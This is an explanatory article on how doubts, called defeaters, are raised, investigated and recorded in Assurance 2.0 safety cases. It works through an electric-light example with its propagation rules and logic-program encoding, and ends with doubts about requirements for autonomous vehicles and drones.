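# Defeaters in assurance cases: how doubts are investigated, resolved and recorded before a case is complete

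## What an assurance case is and what a defeater does to it

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated critical property such as safety or security. Engineers usually call a case for safety a safety case. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) starts from the UK Ministry of Defence's widely quoted definition, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The railway standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 both require a safety case. Certifiers of medical devices increasingly ask for one too, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015).

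Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the figures for airliners. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type, or about one failure per billion flight hours. If testers know only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about even. They would therefore need roughly a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running side by side would take more than a century. Someone who is already 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, however, can expect about ten further hours without failure for each such hour of testing. Developers set out their grounds for that prior confidence in the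 assurance case.

Robin Bloomfield, of City University and the London safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance cases. Much of the field's current vocabulary for describing doubts comes from them.

### The people and the parts

Developers write the case, though the team that writes it may not be the team that builds the system. They have to satisfy themselves that the system is safe and that the case shows why. Evaluators and certifiers then decide, or recommend, whether to deploy the system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, evaluators need to understand the underlying reasons, examine the areas that interest them, and finish with a "sentencing statement" that gives their assessment and decision. They are not expected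 to rebuild the argument or check every detail. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that writing a case cannot create reasons for believing a system safe, because those reasons have to be in the design already. They therefore suspect that it may be impossible to write a case after the fact for a system that uses machine learning.

Rushby gives a small software example, which comes down to three lines:

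1. The developers have tested the software adequately.
2. The version they tested is the version now in service.
3. Therefore the software is correct.

Line 3 is the top claim, the statement the authors want to establish. Lines 1 and 2 are subclaims, each supported by evidence. The evidence for line 1 is the test results and a record of how the testers chose their tests and how much of the software the tests covered. The evidence for line 2 is version-management data. The move from the two subclaims to the top claim is an argument step. The authors attach a narrative justification to each step and each use of evidence, explaining in writing why a reader who accepts the subclaims or evidence should accept the claim they support. A real case is a large tree of such steps.

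The narrative for this step has a gap, because testers can run plenty of tests on the right version and still miss a fault if their oracle, the means by which they judge whether a test has passed, is wrong. The step therefore needs a further claim that only thin testing or a mix-up of versions could leave a fault undetected. A claim like this, which justifies the step itself, is called a sideclaim. In an argument that goes through a system hazard by hazard, the usual sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete. Logically, a sideclaim works like any other subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) keep it separate in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* because most of the remaining doubt often lies in such conditions.

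In many traditional cases, the subclaims in some steps strongly suggest the parent claim without guaranteeing it. In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims and the sideclaim together should entail the parent claim, and authors must flag the gap where they cannot achieve this. Authors may also use only a handful of standard kinds of step, so that both they and their readers know what each one has to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) introduced the method in *Assurance 2.0*, which starts from the complaint that assurance is slow and costly and holds back innovation. They argue for more rigour, because a strict form leaves authors with fewer bewildering choices and exposes doubts.

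### Rebutting and undercutting

Engineers took the word "defeater" from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief, along with John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Pollock published on the subject from 1967, and his *Defeasible Reasoning* explains the distinction with swans. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, a reliable person, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support that Herbert's report gave, without providing any evidence about the colour of swans. Herbert might still be right by accident. But after the warning, it is reasonable again to believe that all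 swans are white, so a defeater can itself be defeated.

In the software example, a crash in service would rebut line 3. A faulty oracle would undercut it, because the test results would no longer be a reason to think the software is correct. The software may well still be correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper works through a case of this kind with a little probability. Let c be the claim that the oracle is sound, and e the evidence that it performed well when engineers checked it against the previous version of the system. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and one measure of that is

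(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The value is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim. Suppose the requirements have changed a little since the previous version. The oracle's good record doesn't show how it handles the changed requirements, because it could have that record whether or not it is sound for the new version. The measure is therefore zero, and evidence that looked fairly strong is worth nothing until somebody learns more about the oracle. The two authors do not want engineers to put real numbers into the formula. They think asking the question informally provides most of the benefit.

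The 2020 paper counts inadequate evidence as undercutting, but the 2022 report uses "undercutting" only for attacks on an argument step and calls attacks on evidence "undermining", a later term.

A more important difference from Pollock follows from the requirement that steps be deductive. Finding a black swan refutes the conclusion that all swans are white but leaves every premise intact, since the swans already observed were still white. Nobody can reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without also rejecting something that led to it. In an Assurance 2.0 case, that means a claim, a piece of evidence or the justification of a step. A successful defeater must therefore undermine something specific that the authors wrote or assumed, which they then have to fix.

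### Confirmation bias

The motive for looking for defeaters is a worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to read information in a way that strengthens what one already believes. People who write an assurance case are prone to it because they are arguing for the system. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases and lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some published objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider this one credible. Hobbs goes further and writes that researchers have shown a case free of this bias to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

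Outside reviewers help, but they tend to be involved only occasionally and mostly near the end, when changes are expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to raise doubts about their own work as they go, deliberately and in writing, and to treat a defeater as a contribution to the case. They compare defeaters to hazards, saying that authors should look for ways their argument can fail just as safety engineers look for ways a system can fail. Some engineers build the entire case out of refuted doubts, a style called eliminative argumentation.

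The argument that the practice reduces bias is plausible, but an author who wants the case to succeed can still choose easy doubts and accept weak answers to them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves wrote in 2024 that the best ways to raise, examine and manage defeaters need further evaluation.

### From doubt to outcome

A defeater begins as a doubt. Someone writing or reviewing the case attaches a note to the part they suspect, which can be a claim, a sideclaim, the justification of a step, an item of evidence or another defeater. The note may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). The case remains open until someone deals with the doubt. Meanwhile, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on that claim, by rules that the electric-light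 example will illustrate.

The next step is to turn the doubt into a specific counter-claim that people can investigate. For example, "Something is off about the testing" might become "the oracle passes outputs that the current requirements forbid". They then build an argument for or against the counter-claim, with its own subclaims and evidence, and record that argument beneath the defeater.

If the investigation confirms the counter-claim, the defeater is *sustained* and the authors must make a change that depends on what the investigators found. If the company shipped a later build than the one it tested, line 2 of the example is false, and the developers have to test the later build or go back to the earlier one. If the oracle is out of date, the case is missing a claim about the oracle. The authors need to add that claim and support it by repairing the oracle and running the tests again.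 If those runs show the software producing a dangerous output, rewriting the argument won't help, because the flaw is in the system. The developers have to fix the software or, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, add a monitor that detects and masks the hazardous condition during operation.

After repairing the case, its authors can mark the defeater as *addressed* and keep it as a comment that explains the problem and its solution. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such comments can be hard to follow, because they concern an argument that no longer exists in that form. Their alternative is to rework the investigation so that it refutes the defeater against the repaired case.

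A doubt may also prove to be a false alarm. The authors then have to *refute* it with an argument showing that the counter-claim is false. They can use evidence that contradicts the counter-claim, or a second defeater that challenges part of the argument for the first. The original case is then unchanged, and the refuted defeater can remain as commentary for later readers who have the same worry. Because full refutations are tedious, the 2022 report allows authors who are satisfied that a defeater fails to leave the refutation unfinished, explain why in words, and manually mark the defeater as addressed. This is practical, but repaired flaws and dismissed doubts then get the same label, so a reviewer has to read the narrative to tell them apart.

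Some legitimate doubts cannot be removed. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults, with good historical grounds for expecting no more than two on any mission, but a third could still occur. The case's authors may accept such a defeater as a *residual risk*, but they must give a written judgement that the risk, meaning the likelihood of the failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, states that if a doubt is significant and nobody can eliminate or mitigate it, the case has failed to achieve its top claim.

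### Indefeasible confidence

People can always think of more doubts, so the method needs a stopping point. In Assurance 2.0, that point is indefeasible confidence, which means the justification is so strong, and doubts have been dealt with so thoroughly, that no credible new information would change the decision. Developers and assessors are both meant to use this test.

Rushby takes the criterion from a long philosophical debate about what knowledge requires beyond true belief. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but she is right only by luck, and learning that the clock had stopped would take that reason away. Developers who test correct software with a broken oracle are in the same position, because their top claim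 is true but their case for it is bad.

The criterion is thus a standard for justification, and authors can meet it and still be wrong. Rushby writes that only an omniscient being could check the truth directly, and that the best people can reach is well-justified belief. Bloomfield and Rushby repeated in December 2025 that indefeasible assurance "does not amount to certainty". Uncertainty always remains about the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, and about whether the evidence is conclusive. Spending more money can reduce both kinds of uncertainty but never eliminate them.

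Even this may seem out of reach, since nobody can know that they have thought of everything. Rushby responds by separating two kinds of weakness in evidence. The first can be reduced by degrees. Testing is always incomplete, for example, but engineers can run more tests or add a different kind of analysis. They must eliminate the second kind, such as a test on the wrong version of the software, which is worthless however often they repeat it. For hazards nobody has thought of, Rushby would have a case's authors state as an explicit sideclaim that their list of hazards is complete, and support it with evidence of their search method, how diligently they applied it, and its past record.

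This lets an assessor see and judge the doubt, which is better than leaving it unspoken. The unknown hazard remains, though, and the assessor can judge the search but cannot inspect what it missed. Bloomfield and Rushby concede in the 2022 report that an argument that goes through a list of hazards does not really show that the system is safe in all circumstances, only that its authors know of none in which it is unsafe.

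## A new electric light: following two levels of doubt through a case

Bloomfield and colleagues show how to handle doubts with a small domestic example. An electrician has installed a new light, and someone wants assurance that it works. The top claim is "the light is OK". One argument step divides it into three subclaims: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. The sideclaim is that nothing else needs considering. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that all four are supported, so the top claim holds.

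Now a reviewer attaches a defeater to the sideclaim: these three cases are not enough. A light that works today may fail next week, and the case is silent about next week. Beneath the defeater, the reviewer lists three ways it could turn out to be right:

- The bulb is OK now but wears out.
- The switch is OK now but soon fails.
- The wiring is OK now but soon fails.

Any one of them would prove the reviewer's point. But the installation uses only long-life bulbs, so a colleague answers the doubt about the bulb with a second-level defeater, "the bulb has a long life". This can be established by showing either that the bulb is an LED or that it has a label guaranteeing 10,000 hours. The evidence is that it is an LED, and nobody investigates the switch or the wiring.

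"These three cases are not enough" is an exploratory defeater, which only has to call its target into question. "The bulb has a long life" is an exact defeater, meaning that its author presents it as the negation of the claim it targets. If it is true, the bulb does not wear out, and that worry is false. The two sentences aren't strictly opposites, because a bulb that is already dead neither has a long life nor is "OK now". Bloomfield and colleagues expect the author to explain in the narrative why one negates the other, and to reword them if necessary.

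### The rules

Every claim and defeater in the case gets one of three values: true, false or unsupported. The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards using the following rules.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption, which the authors have marked as one and justified | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
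| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary step, which needs all its subclaims | Parent claim true if the sideclaim and every subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Step that needs only one of its subclaims | Parent claim true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
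| Exploratory defeater | No effect if false; if true or unsupported, it makes the claim it affects unsupported |
| Exact defeater | Its target takes the opposite value, or is unsupported if the defeater is |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | The defeater counts as false, so it has no effect |

A defeater may point at an argument step or a piece of evidence instead of a claim, in which case it affects the claim directly above that step or evidence. The effect of a true or unsupported defeater on a claim overrides the value the claim would get from its own support.

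"False" has an unusual meaning in the last row, because a residual risk may be a valid doubt. Anyone who disagrees with the decision to accept the risk can challenge it with a new defeater.

### Working out the light's status

Applied to the light, the rules give these values, from the bottom of the reviewer's argument to the top of the case.

| Claim or defeater | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | True | The evidence is present |
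| The bulb has a 10,000-hour label | Unsupported | Nobody has supplied a label |
| The bulb has a long life (exact defeater) | True | Either fact is enough |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out | False | Opposite of the exact defeater |
| The switch is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | Nothing beneath it |
| The wiring is OK now but soon fails | Unsupported | Nothing beneath it |
| These three cases are not enough (exploratory defeater) | Unsupported | None of its three subclaims is true |
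| Nothing else needs considering (sideclaim) | Unsupported | The defeater overrides its support |
| The bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK | All true | Nothing challenges them |
| **The light is OK** | **Unsupported** | Its sideclaim is not true |

The good news about the bulb removes one of the reviewer's three reasons for doubt. The other two remain open, so the doubt still blocks the sideclaim and the status of the top claim does not change.

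The result would have been the same if the reviewer had written "these three cases are not enough" and investigated no further, or if someone had proved that the switch was about to fail. A doubt leaves the sideclaim, and therefore the top claim, unsupported whether it is uninvestigated, partly investigated or sustained.

There are reasons for this seemingly crude treatment. A sustained exploratory defeater may do no more than undercut its target, as the faulty oracle did in the software example, so it can remove the target's support but cannot make the target false. A bare doubt also removes support, because until someone has investigated it, nobody knows whether the support is good. The calculation is meant to find which parts of a case are in dispute, not to settle the dispute. Bloomfield and colleagues differ here from the formal logics of exceptions, which are used to work out what to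 believe, for example about whether birds fly once somebody mentions penguins.

An engineer has to look at the value of the defeater itself to know what to do next. If the defeater is unsupported, the investigation needs more work. If it is true, the main argument, and perhaps the light, needs to change.

The obvious drawback is that anyone can reopen a finished case with one vague sentence. This does little harm during construction, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers will leave some doubts uninvestigated for a while, provided they resolve them before the final evaluation. During that evaluation, though, a reviewer's unexplained "I don't like this" blocks the case until somebody answers it or accepts the risk.

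The wording of the top claim also affects how serious it is for that claim to be "unsupported". If the claim is "the light is OK", unsupported means that more work is needed before anyone can tell. If it is "this argument establishes that the light is OK", unsupported means false for practical purposes.

### Why falsity does not pass upwards

Suppose the electrician tests the bulb and finds it dead. "The bulb is OK" is then false. Under the rules, however, "the light is OK" becomes only unsupported, which seems too weak, because a light with a dead bulb does not work.

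The reason is the logical form of the step. Write L for "the light is OK", B, S and W for the claims about the bulb, switch and wiring, and N for the sideclaim that nothing else needs considering. The step is then an implication:

(N and B and S and W) implies L.

If everything on the left is true, L is true. If B is false, we can't infer anything about L from the implication. Concluding that L is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not P implies not Q" from "P implies Q". For example, a reactor with a spare pump gets enough cooling water if both pumps work, but it may still get enough if one is broken.

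In the light's case the relation holds in both directions, because a light needs its bulb. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that falsity may legitimately pass upwards when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim, given the sideclaim. Their software doesn't allow this, though, because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims and so can't distinguish a necessary part, such as the bulb, from a redundant one, such as a spare pump. Anyone who wants a definite "false" has to add an exact defeater to the argument.

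Because of this caution, the top claim gets the same value whether engineers know that a claim below it is false or someone still has to write a paragraph. A manager who looks only at the top claim can't tell whether the bulb is dead or paperwork is missing.

Doubt does not pass downwards either. A challenge to a definition near the top of a case may mean that everything below it addresses the wrong question. Bloomfield and colleagues considered treating all of it as suspect, but decided against this because no calculation can determine which part of a disputed argument should change.

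### How strong the evidence has to be

The light example simplifies its evidence by going straight from "LED" to "long life". A full case would make two claims here. The lower claim, about something measured, is that the bulb in the fitting is an LED. The upper claim, about something useful, is that the bulb will last. The rules require only that evidence for the measured claim is present. That evidence is weighed in the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

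Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate how easily that move goes wrong with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aeroplanes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. There were 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these aeroplanes had all survived, the figures measured how much damage each part could take without bringing the aeroplane down. Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes, although the figures seem to favour armouring the fuselage.

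To judge how far evidence E supports a claim C, the two authors recommend what they call confirmation measures. One comes from the wartime code-breaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

Like the formula in the oracle example, it compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, the logarithm of that ratio is 0, and the evidence is irrelevant.

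Invented figures can illustrate this for the claim that the bulb has a long life. Suppose that 90% of long-life bulbs are LEDs, but only 5% of the others are. Finding that the bulb is an LED then gives a ratio of 18 and a score of about 1.26, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. Now suppose the only evidence is that the light comes on when someone presses the switch. New bulbs of both sorts nearly always do that, so the score is about 0. Suppose instead that the bulb starts to flicker in its first week, which happens to 1% of long-life bulbs and 20% of the others. The score is then about −1.3, so the flicker is counter-evidence. By the rules, the claim of a long life would be true in the first case, unsupported in the second and false in the third, as long as the measured claim and any sideclaim are true.

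The middle case is useful because its switch test is excellent evidence for a different claim, that the light works now. The original three-part case could have rested entirely on tests like that and provided no evidence about whether the light would work next week.

The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C | E), can be high just because everyone was confident beforehand. Good's measure isolates what the evidence adds. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by the ratio inside the logarithm, so finding the LED turns even odds into 18 to 1.

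A high score can still mislead if the claim has several parts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace is strong evidence that it is the ace of hearts, because the odds against fall from 51:1 to 3:1, a factor of 17. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace is no evidence that it is red, since half the aces are black. Their remedy is to require separate support for each part of a compound claim. Being an LED has no bearing on whether the light works now, so it can't be used as evidence for the whole claim that the light "works now and will go on working".

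The rules do not give a numerical threshold for "strongly". Developers can estimate the probabilities, use rough grades such as "confident" and "surprised", or just think the question through. They have to judge where the threshold lies and defend that judgement in the narrative.

### Steps that need only one subclaim

The reviewer's list differs from the main case in how many subclaims must be true. The light needs its bulb, switch and wiring, so the main step is conjunctive, meaning all its subclaims must be true. The reviewer needs only one of these parts to fail, so the step beneath the defeater is disjunctive, meaning one true subclaim is enough.

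Bloomfield and colleagues argue that disjunctive steps are nearly always wrong in the main line of a case. Take a system with two redundant channels, A and B, that is safe as long as either works. The correct step is conjunctive and requires the system to be safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work. If the step were "A works or B works", the people writing the case could write up only the situation in which A works, although nobody knows in advance which channel will survive. They might also overlook the situation in which both channels work and interfere with each other.

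The same applies to a case that offers two independent arguments for one claim, in the hope that assessors who dislike one will accept the other. If one is enough, the people writing the case can leave the other blank, which defeats the purpose of having two.

The exception is a template that engineers will reuse in different installations. The light example is such a template, so "LED or labelled bulb" is acceptable there. Each actual light has one kind of bulb, and its case will use only the matching branch.

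In an argument against the system, the position is reversed. If the system has to be safe in all three situations, showing that it is unsafe in one is enough to show that it is not safe. This reversal is valid only if safety in the three situations is equivalent to safety overall. If it is merely sufficient for overall safety, reversing the argument is denying the antecedent again.

### Can anyone refute the reviewer?

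Suppose somebody now finishes the investigation. The manufacturer has rated the switch for more presses than it will ever get, and an inspector finds the wiring sound. An exact defeater records each finding, as with the bulb, and all three of the reviewer's reasons become false.

Under the printed rule, a disjunctive step makes its parent claim true if any subclaim is true, and otherwise unsupported. With all three subclaims false, the reviewer's defeater, "these three cases are not enough", is still unsupported, not false as one would expect. It therefore continues to block the sideclaim, and with it the case for the light, even with evidence that the bulb, switch and wiring are sound.

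The rule is logically correct as far as it goes. Write D for the reviewer's defeater and D1, D2 and D3 for its three reasons. The step is

(D1 or D2 or D3) implies D.

This is all the reviewer needs to prove the point. To refute it, one needs the converse:

D implies (D1 or D2 or D3).

In words, if the three checks on the light are not enough, it can only be because the bulb, the switch or the wiring is going to fail. Given that, if all three reasons are false, so is D. The two implications together make D equivalent to its list of reasons, which is the condition Bloomfield and colleagues set for passing falsity upwards. The refutation needs only the converse.

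The converse is a claim that the new list is complete, and it needs support. The list might omit the fuse, for example, or damp getting into the fitting. The reviewer objected that one list of three things was incomplete, and the only way to refute that objection is to show that another list of three things is complete. This isn't circular, because the new list is about future failures and can have its own evidence, but the burden of proof is at least as heavy as it was for the original list.

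The rules allow other ways to make a defeater false. Strong counter-evidence can contradict its claim directly, or the authors can accept it as a residual risk. They can also challenge it with an exact defeater, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend where there is an equivalence. Here, that could be a claim such as "these three cases are enough, because everything in the light will last". An ordinary conjunctive step would support it: the bulb will last, the switch will last and the wiring will last, with the sideclaim that nothing else can fail. If all four are true, the exact defeater is true, the reviewer's defeater is false, and the light is OK again. The completeness claim is now a sideclaim, so the ordinary rule can handle it. The reviewer's own list is no longer used in the calculation, because an exact defeater replaces whatever support its target had.

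According to the paper, answering "A" with "not A", and that with "not not A", achieves nothing, because the denial of a denial is just the original claim. The exact defeater is useful only because of the new evidence that supports it.

The gap in the printed rules affects more than this one doubt. The same report includes a version of the light case built entirely by refutation. Its exact defeater is "the light is faulty", and a disjunctive step lists the possible faults, each of which is then refuted. Under the rules as printed, "the light is faulty" can never become false, so "the light is OK" can never become true. The reasoning is good if the list of faults is complete, but the rule for disjunctive steps needs an extra line saying that if every subclaim is false, and a true sideclaim establishes that there are no others, then the parent claim is false.

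Under the rules, only an exact defeater can refute the defeater above it, although the report's introduction describes second-level defeaters in general as doing so. If a colleague attaches the exploratory defeater "this reviewer knows nothing about lighting", and proves it, the reviewer's doubt becomes unsupported, but an unsupported doubt still blocks. This differs from Pollock's swan example, where learning that Herbert was incompetent was enough to restore the belief that all swans are white. The stricter rule is probably right for a safety case, since discrediting the person who raised a doubt does not answer it.

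### The amended case

The light example treats future failure as a legitimate concern and changes the case rather than trying to refute the reviewer. Strictly, the defeater is only unsupported, not sustained, but the investigation was persuasive enough. The paper acknowledges that the reviewer's argument is developed at such length only to illustrate the rules. In normal practice, a single assumption beneath the defeater, "light could fail in the near future", would have been accepted as obviously true, and the repair would have started at once.

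The fault lies in the word "OK", which the case did not define. The list of bulb, switch and wiring was adequate to show that the light works now, but the top claim seemed to mean more than that. A better-aimed defeater would have challenged the missing definition instead of the sideclaim.

So the amended case starts with a definition. Directly below "the light is OK" comes a more precise claim: the light works now and can be expected to go on working for a stated time, under a stated pattern of use. The authors may go on to express "expected" as a probability. The argument then divides in two:

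- **Now:** the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with the original support.
- **Future:** the bulb, the switch and the wiring will each last for the stated time.

The future branch is built by reversing the reviewer's argument. "The bulb is OK now but wears out" becomes "the bulb will last", which the LED supports directly. Because the branch now argues for the light instead of against it, its step changes from disjunctive to conjunctive. This removes the problem of refuting a list, since everything in the step is meant to be true and falsity no longer has to pass through it.

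The evidence in the example still does not support the top claim that the amended light is OK. The "now" branch is true, but the "future" branch is unsupported. Its claim about the bulb is true, but its claims about the switch and the wiring have nothing beneath them. The case now shows what is missing: a rating for the switch, an inspection of the wiring, and some reason to think that nothing else in the light will fail. When someone supplies these, the top claim becomes true.

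The authors can then mark the reviewer's defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment, a practice that the drone and autonomous-vehicle cases show in more detail. The order matters because a defeater marked as addressed no longer takes part in the calculation. If they had marked it in the original case without changing anything else, the sideclaim would have regained its support and the top claim would have returned to true.

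### Valid, sound and closed

Before the reviewer arrived, the three-part case would have passed several of the tests people use to judge whether an argument is finished. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between these tests.

An argument is *valid* if every claim has a step beneath it and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted residual risk. Validity depends only on form, so replacing "bulb" with an unrelated word throughout the light case would not change whether the argument is valid.

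It is *deductively valid* if its reasoning steps also have no gaps. The original case meets this test if "OK" means "works now". If "OK" also means "will work next month", there is a gap between the three subclaims and the top claim. Authors who can't fill a gap may identify it as a residual risk and justify accepting it.

An argument is *sound* if its content has also passed scrutiny: people have read the narratives and found them convincing, the evidence strongly favours the claims that rest on it, the assumptions are credible and the residual risks are tolerable. It is *indefeasibly sound* if that judgement is also indefeasible. The original light case is not indefeasibly sound, because a single question about next week was enough to undermine it.

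A case is *open* if it still has unfinished work: a claim without support, a disconnected piece of argument, or an active defeater (one that nobody has refuted or accepted). Otherwise it is *closed*.

The original light case was closed because nobody had raised a doubt that was still outstanding. A case can therefore be closed either because every serious objection has been dealt with or because no one has thought of any. A complete case in Assurance 2.0 must be closed, but it is harder to decide whether the search for doubts was good enough for closure to be meaningful.

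### What the software checks

Clarissa is a set of research tools that Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas built on top of ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases. The editor prevents many errors of form as the user draws the argument, and a validity plugin works out the status of each claim. A separate plugin estimates confidence numerically.

The software treats every step as sound by default, and reviewers attach a defeater to any step they reject. Its designers chose this over having reviewers tick a box beside each step they had checked, because a defeater records the reason for an objection. But when no one objects, a step that three experts have examined looks the same as one that nobody has read. Tick boxes would have shown which steps had been checked.

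The propagation rules also translate into logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer finds what follows. For the light, with shortened names and the supporting facts for the main case left out, the program would look something like this:

```
light_ok        :- bulb_ok, switch_ok, wiring_ok, nothing_else.
nothing_else    :- survey, -not_enough.

not_enough      :- bulb_wears_out.
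not_enough      :- switch_fails.
not_enough      :- wiring_fails.

-bulb_wears_out :- long_life.
long_life       :- led.
led.
```

The symbol `:-` means "holds if", and a minus sign means that the program can prove the statement false. The last line is a fact. From it the computer derives `long_life`, and then that the bulb does not wear out. To establish `light_ok` it needs `nothing_else`, and for that it needs `-not_enough`. No line in the program has `-not_enough` on the left, so the search stops there, which is the difficulty over refutation in another form. The missing line would be:

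```
-not_enough :- -bulb_wears_out, -switch_fails,
               -wiring_fails, no_other_way.
```

The final condition, `no_other_way`, is the completeness claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues use a system called s(CASP) for this because it has two kinds of "not". One means that a statement is provably false, and the other means only that the program has failed to prove it. If the program can prove neither a statement nor its negation, the statement is unsupported. Most programming languages have no convenient way to distinguish unsupported statements from false ones.

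The same system can also check the meaning of the claims for problems, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a language model can translate the claims into logical form, and s(CASP) then checks properties such as consistency and certain kinds of completeness. These checks can reveal that two claims contradict each other, but not whether either is true. Somebody still has to check that the translation is faithful.

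People therefore have to make most of the substantive judgments. They decide whether a doubt bears on the claim it points to, since the software treats every doubt as relevant. They also decide whether one sentence is the negation of another and select an option in the editor to say so, which the software does not check. They judge the narratives, the evidence, the assumptions and the residual risks. The software keeps track of what each open doubt affects, which is useful in a case with hundreds of claims, where people can easily lose track. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used alternative way of drawing cases, a refuted claim is marked with a large X, and experts decide informally how much of the rest of the case is affected.

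It is unclear whether the software can yet do all the bookkeeping. According to the May 2024 report, the implementation "does not currently support refutational reasoning", so it could not then assign the value false. By September 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby had described a validity plugin that evaluates cases by the three-valued rules and shows users which defeaters they have refuted. According to the abstract of Bloomfield's talk *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (SoS-VO), the Clarissa tools also propagate refutations through a case. The research version has probably supported refutational reasoning since about September 2024.

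There is no such statement for the commercial editor. The October 2022 announcement, Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, covers defeater nodes, a narrative for each response, and options for hiding addressed doubts. Adelard now advertises a newer format aligned with Assurance 2.0 and automated checks of an argument's structure, but doesn't mention refutation. The only later ASCE release in Adelard's *News* is an August 2024 interface for writing custom extensions. A team that depends on the feature could test it in a few minutes by entering the light example, adding evidence that the switch and the wiring will last, and seeing what happens to the reviewer's doubt.

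## Autonomous systems and drones: writing down doubts that have been settled

An assurance case for an autonomous vehicle accumulates dozens of doubts over several years, while engineers leave, software changes and new assessors arrive. People can't be expected to remember how each doubt ended, as they could with the reviewer's doubt about the light, so somebody has to write down what each one was, what the team did about it and why.

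Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) worked through an example in *Safety case templates for autonomous systems*, which Adelard prepared for Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. A template is a partly built argument that engineers adapt to their own system. These templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and changes after deployment. The team had in mind a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone.

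### Eighteen doubts about requirements

A safety case usually argues that a system meets its safety requirements, so it also has to show that these are the right requirements. The templates split the second claim into three. Requirements are *well-defined* if engineers can build to them and test against them, which means they must be, among other things, unambiguous, consistent, feasible and traceable. They are *complete* if they cover every applicable safety issue, which even clear requirements can fail to do, and *valid* if meeting them would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

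At two workshops in June and July 2020, specialists from Adelard, the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and elsewhere, including some from the United States and Germany, brainstormed reasons why the arguments might fail. The June workshop dealt with requirements, and the team published a list of 18 doubts about them. For each doubt, the team noted which part of the argument it affects, whether it arises for the whole system or for the machine-learning component, and what developers might do about it.

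Some of the doubts concern people. Requirements engineers may have limited expertise, and an operator checking the machine's decision may be swayed by it. Others concern time, such as requirements that overlook the long-term calibration of sensors. For four of the doubts, the team suggests revising the requirements throughout development. Two others are that developers may find no practicable way to control a risk through the design, and that they may find none through the operator. For these two, the options include not deploying the system.

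One doubt can undermine several claims. If engineers can't derive test cases from a requirement, it is not well-defined. It may also be invalid, because a requirement too vague to test may fail to capture the dangerous situation. The team therefore advises checking each doubt against every claim it could affect.

All 18 doubts fitted somewhere in the existing argument, and the team took this as some assurance that the structure was sound. This is weak evidence, because the experts were there to criticise that argument, and people who start from an argument tend to raise doubts about what is already in it.

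### From doubt to ordinary claim

The templates show how to bring some of these doubts into the case in two stages. In the first, the team writing the case attaches the doubts to the claim that the requirements are well-defined. The team starts with the confidence that the evidence gives the claim, assesses how much the doubts reduce it, and restates the claim with the confidence that remains. If the team has dealt with the doubts well enough, the two levels of confidence are effectively equal. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this calculation as a research topic and expect many teams to rely on qualitative judgement.

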